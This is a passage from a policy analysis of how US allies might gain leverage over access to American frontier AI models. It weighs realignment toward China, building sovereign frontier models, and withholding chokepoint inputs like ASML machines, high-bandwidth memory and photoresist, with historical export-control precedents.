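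Good Chinese open-weight models also give an ally less reason to change sides. Suppose American protection is worth 60 a year to an ally, and the open models it can run at home are worth 40. A full partnership with China would provide better AI, worth 50, but would end the protection. If Washington refused it access to American models, the ally would still get 100 by staying, compared with 50 by leaving. Its threat to leave would be credible only if it valued the protection at less than 10.

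If Beijing stopped publishing the weights of its best models, the AI available to the ally without a partnership might be worth only 20. The ally would then realign if it valued American protection at less than 30. Chinese export controls could thus make the threat to realign more believable, although the ally would be worse off.

Doubts about American protection would have a similar effect, because an ally that no longer expected American help in a war would have less to lose by leaving. If a growing AI lead also made the United States less interested in its allies, more of them might stop expecting that help, though they would still have to decide whether China was safer.

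### Kazakhstan and the two blocs

Some countries have much less American protection to lose. Kazakhstan belongs to both China's AI organisation and Pax Silica, a US initiative launched in 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, data centres and models for AI. By September 2026 Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June. The Chinese organisation had 29 founding members.

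Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he attended a signing ceremony in Shanghai. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's government signed a deal earlier in the year, worth up to $10 billion and involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, according to local officials. Kazakhstan has minerals that AI developers need and cheap electricity for data centres, but Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, describes its position as "very precarious".

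Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says in the same article that such "swing countries" have influence because Beijing needs to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a large network of allies. Japan is more valuable to both powers than Kazakhstan, but if neither expects it to change sides, neither has to compete for it. Blankenship likewise found that allies near important sea passages got no extra reassurance from Washington, even though they were valuable to it.

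Some allies are also swing countries. Tran counts South Korea, which has a defence treaty with the United States, as a "technological swing state" along with Singapore and India. In Tran's account, such states delay commitments, align with each power on selected matters and mediate between competing rules. Waiting is useful because an early choice could tie a country to technology that later loses out. But the influence Tran describes is mostly over standards and certification. South Korea might help write the rules for testing AI and still have no assured access to an American model.

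Washington has considered making countries choose between its AI initiatives and China's. On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity, a larger group than Pax Silica's members. According to Brookings, the draft describes joining Pax Silica as a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that countries that also joined China's framework would lose their place. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. In October, however, the department said publicly that countries could not be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision.

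China presented itself as the more open partner. An article in the state-run Global Times, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), quoted Chinese observers who called the American approach zero-sum and praised China's as cooperative. Two months later, however, Beijing proposed its own export controls.

The draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also apply to a joint project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. A country that accepted it might therefore give up other alternatives to American AI as well as the Chinese one.

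### How the threats compare

The five tests give different results for full realignment and for smaller steps towards China:

| Test | Keep Chinese open-weight models ready | Join China's AI organisation | Change sides fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the ally do it? | Yes, if it has the chips and staff | Yes | Partly, because US rules cover some of its exports |
| Would it do so if refused? | Yes | Perhaps, if it can afford to lose its place in Pax Silica | Very unlikely while it relies on American protection |
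| Would it hurt the United States? | Very little | Somewhat, if others followed | Severely, if the ally supplies chips or chipmaking machines |
| Would it take effect in time? | Yes, if the ally prepares | Yes | Uncertain, since China needs years to turn new machines into chips |
| Would the ally refrain if Washington agreed to its demand? | No, it would keep the models anyway | Yes, it could decline to join | Uncertain, once it has built close ties with China |

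The best argument for threatening full realignment is that it would do the United States enormous harm. Suppose losing a major chip supplier to China would harm the United States by 500 units. Even if Washington saw only a 1% chance of this, it should be willing to give up as much as 5 units to prevent it. Forethought wants allies to raise that chance by building a relationship with China.

But such a relationship would also make Washington less sure that a concession would keep the ally. Suppose the ally's chance of leaving rose to 10% if it was refused and to 8% even if it got what it asked for. A concession would then reduce the risk by only two percentage points, so it would be worth at most 10 to the United States. If the ally could convince Washington that it would stay once it had access, the concession would be worth up to 50.

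Forethought also wants allies to support American foreign policy, so that the United States has a reason to keep them strong. This support would reassure Washington but make an ally's threat to leave less credible. An ally could address both concerns by keeping its contacts with China limited and visible, and by specifying which American assurances would end them. Selling China advanced chipmaking machines would be a poor first step, because the ally could not take back what China had learned from them.

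Joining China's AI organisation is a smaller threat, but Washington could easily see whether the ally had joined. The State Department's draft suggests that officials care about membership. If they carried out their threat of exclusion, however, the ally would lose its place in Pax Silica, and China has promised only easier licensing and a voice in discussions about rules in return. Japan would probably consider that a bad deal.

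An ally may do better not to promise that it will never work with China. An exclusivity clause would remove an option that could become valuable later, if Chinese models improved or American protection became less reliable. Once the ally had signed, the United States would also have one less reason to offer it good terms. An ally with no intention of leaving might sign without asking for much, because it would give up little today. If it does plan to sign, it should ask for assured access in return before doing so.

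## Building frontier models without the leader

An ally that trusts neither the United States nor China could try to build frontier models itself, most likely together with other allies. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written in the days after the June ban, Leicht (2026) made the fullest estimate of the cost, about $500 billion over four years. His plan assumes that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that allies cannot count on the United States to share them. He is not sure of either assumption, but argues that if both are true, no cheaper plan would be enough. He also doubts that governments will ever pay for the project.

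### What a frontier project would cost

Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude. His main items are:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies in the member countries | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the data centres open | 25 |
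| Electricity and power grids | 13 |
| American AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The chips would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, and Leicht thinks the project might need as much computing as one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would have few customers at first, so it could use most of that computing for research. He warns against using the famously low training costs of some Chinese models as a guide. A few million dollars may pay for the final training run, but not for the experiments that lead up to it, the later stages of training, or the AI agents that now write much of a developer's code.

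The staff budget is high because the project, unlike American companies, could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value. Seven founders would share about $2.5 billion, and some 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion, or around $13 million each over four years. Another $10 billion is budgeted for 150 senior researchers. At the salaries Leicht assumes, $5–8 million a year, they would cost only $3–5 billion, but the difference is about 1% of the project's total budget. At least $10 billion more would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving their old employers. Leicht wants most recruits to come from the leading American labs because they would bring unpublished techniques. This may stop working as the labs share less with their own employees.

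Leicht would buy up companies such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha for their staff and data, but would not build the project around them, since none has come close to the frontier. He also rejects the hope of finding a new method that needs less computing power. He thinks that if such a method exists, an American lab with more chips will probably find it first.

If all went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch. In June, Leicht estimated in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours (Reed, 2026) that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would become harder to buy and the American labs would move further ahead. Nearly six months have passed, so by his estimate the cost is now close to $600 billion.

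The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could together afford $125 billion a year, and they would own the resulting company, much as European states took stakes in Airbus. But their finance ministers would have to borrow for a venture that has no proven customers, that Washington might try to stop, and that many of their voters might dislike. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share. For now he would rather see allies host data centres for American labs in return for guaranteed access to the labs' models. He would turn to the joint project only if that failed and governments really wanted it.

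### What allies are building now

South Korea has come closest to adopting the goal. In June 2025 its government started a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. By August 2026 it had cut the field from five teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each team was to get about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, for six months. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team (Ahn, 2026, *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three National AI Teams*).

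The results were modest. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. A fourth model, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47, but the ministry eliminated it because evaluators found it less useful in practice. Motif objected (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

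Anthropic's preview of Mythos in April convinced South Korean officials that the competition had entered a different phase, and by September they were publicly reconsidering the programme. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that countries without frontier AI could fall much further behind (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). In October his ministry announced a second, much larger programme for 2027. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), most of it in 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest in training data. On 2 December parliament approved a budget with 4.6 trillion won for this purpose (Kim, *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI*, 2026). Private investors are supposed to raise the total to about 16 trillion won ($12 billion), but in late October Bae had not yet decided whether to set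 up a special company for the project (Seo, *Frontier AI Was Not a Presidential Order*, 2026).

The new programme's stated aim is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). South Korea's models trail the best Chinese ones, which trail the best American ones. If open models stay five to twelve months behind proprietary ones, the gap Tran cites, South Korea could achieve its aim and still be up to a year behind the United States.

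Japan is spending on a similar scale for a narrower purpose. Noetra, a company with 44 corporate and institutional investors, including Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, plans to develop AI for robots. *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a $6 billion bet with state backing. The government has allocated ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) up to March 2027 (*Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots*, 2026). Noetra plans a data centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, which would draw 140 megawatts (James, *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, 2026). That is around 2.5% of the power Leicht's project would need.

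European efforts rely more on companies. On 2 December, Mistral, which publishes the weights of models such as Large 4, agreed to work with the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, to secure computing power for advanced models in Europe. Kim (2026) reported in *Korea Spends 9.4 Trillion Won to Join the AI Top Three* that Airbus, BMW, SAP and Siemens joined a wider agreement on computing and industrial AI the same day. Britain has a £500 million fund for its own AI companies. The EU also plans "gigafactories", large data centres for training AI, which Leicht cites as an example of a good idea that the European Commission has watered down.

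American spending is far larger. Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster of computers from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. South Korea's state investment for 2027 would cover that rent for less than three months, and equals just over 1% of the roughly $286 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025.

### A threat that matures late

Noetra expects to start building its data centre in April 2027 and to switch it on in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Until then it will use computers that other Japanese companies operate. South Korea's larger programme begins in March 2027. Leicht's coalition would need two years from its launch, which has no set date. Any of these projects could come too late to influence Washington.

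An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a home-built model would bring the allies 40 a year, after the cost of keeping it up to date, and waiting a year makes any benefit worth a tenth less. If the allies used their own model, American companies would lose 30 a year. But they would lose it only this year and in the next two, because after that they could sell the same computing capacity to someone else. The table gives the total value today of each gain or loss:

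| When the model is ready | Gain to the allies if it keeps up | Gain to the allies if its value halves every year | Loss to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 400 | 73 | 81 |
| In two years | 324 | 59 | 24 |
| In four years | 262 | 48 | 0 |

The longer the allies take to build their own frontier model, the less they gain from it and the less the United States loses, but their gain shrinks slowly while the American loss shrinks quickly. A model that takes four years could therefore be well worth building and still win no concession from the United States.

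The middle columns show why staying at the frontier matters as much as reaching it. Suppose the project costs 100 to build. Allies that could keep their model up to date would go ahead even if the project took four years, but those that expected the model to fall behind would lose money by building it, so their threat to do so would be a bluff. Leicht thinks a new frontier model would help for only about three months before it needed a successor. American companies pay for successors partly out of sales, whereas the allies' project would need subsidies and perhaps protection from American competitors in its home market.

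South Korea's first programme has already run into this problem. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, points out that the programme was originally meant to build a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to drop the first programme's models if the second succeeds, according to Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

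The threat would have more value if Washington looked ahead. American officials might offer something now to stop a project they expected to hurt them in 2029, if they also expected to still need the allies' markets then. But they would have to believe the project was likely to succeed, and earlier attempts give them little reason to.

### American chips and American pressure

South Korea, Japan and Leicht's coalition would all train their models on Nvidia chips, so Washington could stop them by refusing export licences. Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government that kept foreigners away from Fable 5 would let a foreign project buy three million chips to build an equivalent. Some Americans argue for selling chips to China because China will try harder to make its own if the United States cuts it off. That argument would not protect the allies, because Europe would probably go without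 chips rather than try to make them.

The project would also need American AI agents to write its code until it had a good model of its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. Chinese open-weight agents could replace the American ones, but Leicht expects that using them would make the work even harder.

Nvidia would be the allies' most useful supporter in Washington. It wants many customers instead of a few very large ones, and it has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. In case Nvidia's support isn't enough, Leicht also proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chip sales, the coalition would withhold chipmaking machines, materials and perhaps memory chips. The allies would ask only to go on buying chips. But they would be using their strongest means of pressure to protect the project,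 and could not easily use it to win access to American models as well. The project's safety would depend on how credible this second threat was.

Washington could also respond by putting pressure on other parts of the relationship, as it did when South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. An ally that announces a frontier project exposes itself to this pressure years before it has a model to fall back on. Democracies could not keep the plan secret either. South Korean legislators have already demanded the first draft budget of a programme less than a fortieth the size of Leicht's.

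Leicht thinks the allies' poor reputation could help them, because American officials may assume that the project will fail like its predecessors and not bother to stop the first shipments of chips. The data centres might be running by the time the officials changed their minds. The allies could plausibly build a model this way, but it would not help them bargain, because officials who expect the project to fail have no reason to offer anything for its cancellation. If the allies convinced those officials that the project would succeed, they might get an offer, but they might also lose the chips.

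Smaller projects face less danger. Nvidia is openly helping Noetra, and Washington has little reason to object to a robot model that runs on American chips. Chips that reach Japan or South Korea before a dispute will also keep working during it. Those countries can build some capacity without provoking anyone, as long as they stay well short of the frontier.

### Would a slightly worse model be enough?

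Most users do not need the best model. Bae argues that industry often needs AI that suits a particular field, is secure enough, and has the right cost and speed, rather than a huge frontier model. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, plans to install the model it is developing on customers' computers so that manufacturers don't have to send their data elsewhere. Smaller models are also getting better, as Z.ai's recent releases suggest. A "fast follower", Leicht's term for a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, might therefore give an ally most of what it needs.

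A follower that released its weights could also hurt American companies. Suppose an American company can charge a high price for a new model for twelve months, until the next one replaces it. If a free equivalent appeared after four months, the company would lose most of that income for the other eight. In the interview, Reed suggested presenting such a project to Washington as a favour, because the best open model in the world would no longer be Chinese.

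Leicht replied that the United States would resist this plan for both commercial and security reasons. American companies worth a trillion dollars or more depend on selling models that nobody else has, and the follower would undercut them after four months. American security agencies would also have only four months to prepare for each new dangerous capability before terrorists and hostile states could download a model that had it.

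The damage would also depend on how soon Chinese developers publish equivalent models. If they already did so six months after the American release, an allied model after four months would end the American company's high prices only two months sooner. An allied follower would do much more harm if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights or fell further behind.

Leicht's more basic objection is that a second-best model will not protect an ally if the United States restricts its best models and those models are decisive. If the United States does not restrict them, the ally can buy them and does not need its own. He adds that following may become harder. Some followers copy the best models, partly through distillation, which they could not do if those models were secret. Others work independently and spend nearly as much as the leaders to get a worse result.

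The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, such as a restriction that ends after a few weeks or covers only some uses. During the 18 days in June, an ally with its own model a few months behind the frontier could have moved essential services to that model if it had prepared for the switch. Such a model therefore improves the ally's impasse payoff, even if the ally does not intend to leave.

But an ally can download Chinese models at almost no cost, so it should count only what its own model adds beyond them. Its own model adds most where regulators or security services would reject a Chinese system, and it may also add a lot in defence. Sakana set up a subsidiary for defence and intelligence work in November. Leicht accepts that followers weaken American leverage a little, and he favours policies that encourage them as long as governments do not mistake them for frontier projects.

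### The project as a bargaining threat

Leicht's project and a fast follower are very different threats when judged by the five tests. Allies could pay for the $500 billion project together, but they could not complete it without chips that Washington controls. A follower is feasible, since South Korean and French companies already train large models and need far fewer chips than Leicht's project would.

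If the United States refused an ally access to its models, the ally would be more likely to build its own than to align with China, because it could build one and remain in the alliance. South Korea's parliament has approved money for a frontier programme while the country still has access to American models. Leicht's project is much less believable. A refusal would make the project more attractive, but would also suggest that Washington might refuse to supply the chips for it.

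A rival at the frontier would seriously harm the United States by taking customers from American companies and ending Washington's control over who can use the most dangerous capabilities. A follower would do less harm, and most of that harm would occur only if the Chinese alternatives disappeared. Some followers already exist and can help in a dispute next year, while the frontier project would take until at least the end of 2028, even if governments launched it tomorrow.

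The last test, whether the allies would stop if Washington met their demand, is the hardest for Leicht's project. He wants each government to commit money that it cannot take back, so that members do not drop out under American pressure. But this also prevents them from offering to drop out in exchange for a concession. Suppose the United States would lose 200 if the allies built a frontier model. Before the allies commit the money, Washington might put the chance that they will build one at 10% if it refuses them access to American models and 2% if it grants access. A concession worth up to 16 would then make sense. After they commit the money, the chance might be 80% either way, and Washington would gain nothing from a concession.

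The threat would therefore be worth most once the allies had agreed on sites, founders and national contributions and were visibly ready to start, but had not yet started. A follower has little value as a threat at any stage. Mistral and LG would keep training models even if Washington guaranteed access tomorrow, and their governments would have no reason to stop them.

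## Withholding chips, tools and other inputs

Allies already make inputs that they could withhold from the United States. American companies design the best AI chips but depend on allies to make them. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's processors from silicon wafers. It uses ASML's lithography machines to project the circuit pattern onto photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that comes mostly from Japan. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and most of these come from South Korea. Each input is a chokepoint, meaning that others depend on it and cannot quickly replace it.

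### What each ally controls

The last column is a rough estimate of how soon a stoppage would reduce the supply of AI chips.

| Input | Main suppliers | Government that licenses exports | Stocks | Time until chip supply falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | Machines already in factories | Seven to nine months |
| Repairs and parts for installed machines | ASML | Netherlands | Spare parts near customers | Weeks, then steadily worse |
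| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% | South Korea | Probably small | Weeks to a few months |
| Photoresist for EUV machines | Three Japanese firms, about 90% in 2019 | Japan | Up to ten months, if buyers prepare | When stocks run out |
| Fabrication of processors | TSMC, most leading AI processors | Taiwan | Finished chips only | Weeks |

ASML builds about 70 EUV machines a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute. Its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also print fairly advanced chips, and its only competitor in DUV is Nikon of Japan. Export control is a national matter under EU law, so the Dutch government would decide whether to withhold ASML's machines.

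The memory shares are for revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The American company Micron has about 18%, so a Korean stoppage would leave American chip designers with less than a fifth of today's supply, and they could not replace the rest soon. Ifeng's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 369%* (2026) reports that most of the big new memory factories will not open until 2028, and that buyers now worry more about getting memory at all than about its price.

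The photoresist figure comes from The Japan Times (2019) and covers Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Japan is less dominant in chipmaking equipment. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) puts ASML and Tokyo Electron together at about 30% of that market, behind three American companies with 40%.

### Machines, repairs and chips

A ban on new EUV machines would take the longest to hurt. According to Live in the Future, a customer needs four to six months to install and test one. ASML's *Meeting the challenge of the global chip shortage through collaboration* explains that a wafer then passes through more than 3,000 steps, which can take months. If the chips take three months, a machine that ASML fails to deliver today would have produced its first ones seven to nine months from now. Even then, the chipmaker would lose only growth. For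 example, if it had 100 machines and another 20 on order for the year, it would end up with a sixth less capacity than planned. It could also get more out of the machines it has, and *How critical is ASML to GPU progress* suggests that these could still support half a generation of progress, though it also relays a guess that the disappearance of ASML would cause a world recession.

Ending repairs would affect every installed machine. ASML's engineers work in customers' factories, and much of what they know comes from experience that a manual can't replace. ASML keeps spare parts close to customers and fills more than 99% of requests within 24 hours, so local stocks would help at first. But if 3% of working machines broke down each month and nobody could fix them, a chipmaker with 100 machines would have about 69 working after a year. A bill in the US Congress would use the same method against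 China by banning both the sale and servicing of advanced machines there. TrendForce expected that losing parts and service would make it much harder for Huawei and its chipmaker SMIC to advance.

A ban on memory exports would take effect faster than a ban on new machines, because an AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The speed at which data moves between memory and processor typically limits a model's size and how many requests it can serve, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. A stoppage in Taiwan would take effect just as fast and do more damage, because Micron could supply some memory but no other company could take over most of TSMC's work.

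None of these bans would shut down an American data centre. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing and expects to add 25 each quarter, reaching 200 in a year. If chip deliveries stopped for three months, it would have 175 at the end of the year and reach 200 three months late. In general, a stoppage would delay American growth by about as long as it lasted. Washington might fear even a short delay if China were close behind, but American developers could keep training models throughout the dispute, while an ally without access to frontier AI would still lack it.

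### Why suppliers hesitate

A government that imposed such a ban would cut some of its most valuable companies off from their main customers. According to Tech Policy Press, less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. Its largest customer is Taiwan's TSMC, so to hurt American AI developers, the Netherlands would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan, a partner that had done nothing wrong. The damage would also spread to other European firms, because ASML buys from them. It spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

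American parts further weaken the threat. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source for every EUV machine, another in California makes inspection tools, and ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. *The Fab visualizations* puts the US share of ASML's supplier spending at only about 13%, but that share includes essential inputs, so Washington could stop the production of EUV machines even though it could not restart it.

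Washington can also use the foreign direct product rule, which lets it block sales of goods that foreigners make with American technology or software. If the Dutch government banned ASML from shipping a machine to Taiwan, Washington could retaliate by blocking ASML's sales to other customers, but it could not force ASML to ship the machine.

South Korea's memory makers might suffer less than ASML because they can switch production from HBM to ordinary memory. SK hynix switched some of its production when customers were slow to approve its newest HBM (Kwon 2026, *Samsung Expected to Overtake SK hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Sales*). Ordinary memory is also scarce, and sales of the main type, DDR, rose by 500% in a year. Samsung and SK hynix sold an estimated $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month, and could recover part of that by selling ordinary memory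 instead.

But data centres buy most of the world's ordinary memory too, so South Korea would have to find other buyers for it or let American companies have it. It would also have to break contracts. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business* (Hsiao, 2026). Micron would be the obvious replacement and might keep the customers afterwards.

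### The negotiations over ASML

The Netherlands has the most experience of bargaining over a chokepoint. The United States wanted it to stop ASML from selling machines to China, which tested its power to refuse a request rather than its power to withhold machines from American suppliers. The Dutch government had already given way once, in 2019, when it withdrew the licence to export EUV machines to China after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House.

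In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and asked allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the following month that Washington could not simply impose such changes "because the Americans need us too". President Joe Biden raised the matter with Rutte in January 2023. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit exports of DUV machines as well.

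The Dutch controls followed in June 2023 and covered the most precise DUV machines. In September, however, the government gave ASML licences to keep shipping them until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. American officials were angry, and the Dutch government had not expected so many sales. In January it revoked licences for the two newest models.

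In October 2023, the United States claimed the right to license some less precise Dutch machines itself if they contained any American content. In September 2024, the Netherlands introduced its own licences for those machines, which ended the American claim. In December, the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control the re-export of ASML machines from other countries.

There is some evidence that the Netherlands had bargaining power. The first American controls hurt American companies, especially Lam Research, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching tools were helping China manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, called the controls a "down payment". One former official told Dylan that they were a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly. ASML also gained a year of very profitable sales between the deal and the end of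 the licences.

Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hold back China, and the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. Former American officials said they could have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning and held back mainly because Biden valued alliances. Some regretted not pushing harder, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

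guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, goes further and argues that ASML brought the Netherlands more American pressure than it would otherwise have faced. This seems right. Washington had no reason to press a country that sold China nothing important, and IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that it even brought its support for Ukraine into the talks. The pressure also returned after each concession, because Chinese companies found new uses for the machines they could still get. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that China's several hundred DUV machines could print millions of high-end chips this year.

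The claim about leverage is less certain. In bargaining theory, a good threat works even if nobody mentions it, but the officials would still need to have had it in mind. They did worry that allies might "design out" American parts, so that American rules no longer applied to their products. A slow Dutch effort to do without American suppliers seems to have mattered more than a sudden embargo, which nobody expected.

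Umair Ghori of Bond University argues that the Netherlands would shift the balance of leverage in its favor overnight if it merely hinted that its controls on China were conditional. The officials' account makes this doubtful, since the United States could have imposed its own controls as long as ASML's machines contained American technology.

The present dispute will be a harder test, because the current administration is less reluctant than Biden's to coerce allies. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of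 sales are at risk.

Dutch ministers had already travelled to Washington twice by late June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November, the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) described one of the strongest Dutch warnings yet. In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). If Congress drops or softens the servicing ban, the Dutch will have done better than Dylan's account predicts, though ASML's American customers and suppliers may also have lobbied against the ban.

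### Japan's controls on South Korea

Japan has used its control of a chokepoint against a friendly country. In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labourers in the 1940s. In July 2019, Japan began requiring its companies to get approval for every shipment to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, all chemicals used in chipmaking, instead of exporting them under a general licence. Japan's official reason was compliance with its export control law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, according to EY (2019).

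Japan never formally banned a shipment, but the uncertainty was enough to change what Korean companies bought. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, shows that their response differed by chemical. Imports of Japanese photoresist rose by 92% in the first month, fell by two thirds two months later, and were back to normal after a year. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by 82% in the first month and did not recover before the study period ended in December 2020.

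According to Kim, the controls made companies want to stockpile Japanese chemicals in case of a ban, but also to buy elsewhere to avoid the extra paperwork. Japan supplied about 94% of South Korea's imported photoresist before the dispute, so buyers had few alternatives and stockpiled, but it supplied only 43% of the country's imported hydrogen fluoride, so they switched suppliers. Korean companies also began to stockpile or replace some Japanese inputs that the controls did not cover, presumably because they feared those would be next.

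The Japanese suppliers helped their customers get around the controls. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian company that belonged to JSR. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls reduced Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 88%, but exports to the United States nearly doubled and Japan's production of chip-related goods did not fall. A supplier can therefore lose little by withholding goods if it finds other buyers. The Netherlands would not find other buyers for EUV machines, since nearly all the companies that can use them are in the United States and its Asian partners.

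South Korea also began to produce more of the chemicals itself. Its companies moved quickly on hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials built a 15-tonne plant for it, according to Aju Daily. Photoresist was harder, since Tokyo Ohka Kogyo told Taipei Times (2019) that a new photoresist takes up to two years to develop. SK Materials planned to start in 2022 with a type for older DUV machines.

South Korea did not concede quickly. It removed Japan from its own list of preferred trading partners, complained to the World Trade Organization, and refused to renew an agreement on sharing military intelligence, which worried the United States. Shilov (2019) reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* that Japan began to allow three-year licences for photoresist in December 2019. Japan lifted the remaining controls in June 2023, three months after a summit restored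 normal trade relations. Shortly before that summit, a new South Korean government had offered to compensate the labourers from a Korean fund, which was close to what Japan wanted. The change of president explains this offer better than the controls do, since they had been losing their force for nearly four years. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, cites the case as a warning that coercion turns ordinary trade into a reason to separate.

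### China's controls on rare earths

China had more success against the United States. It produces 92% of the world's refined rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, robots and weapons, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began to require licences to export several of these metals and the magnets, and it issued the licences slowly. By Adamas Intelligence's calculation, it exported 46 tonnes of magnets to the United States in May, 93% less than the monthly average in 2024. Ford temporarily stopped making its Explorer in Chicago that month.

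The United States agreed to a truce on tariffs in Geneva in May. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) notes that Trump had repeatedly promised not to lower tariffs without Chinese concessions, and that China seemed to have made none. Rare earths were probably only one reason for the truce, since the tariffs were also hurting American importers and the worst shortages came later. After Geneva, China continued to delay licences until the two sides met again in London. According to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, they settled on a framework on 11 June under which China would resume exports, which it had severely restricted for two months.

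China kept the threat available. In October 2025 it greatly widened its rare earth controls, then suspended the expansion as part of a larger deal with Trump. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November, with the suspension about to expire, Beijing extended it by just two months. The United States has looked for other sources. Its defence department bought a stake in the American mining company MP Materials in July 2025, and Pax Silica is partly meant to secure minerals. But the news coverage of a two-month extension suggests that the United States has not yet replaced Chinese supplies.

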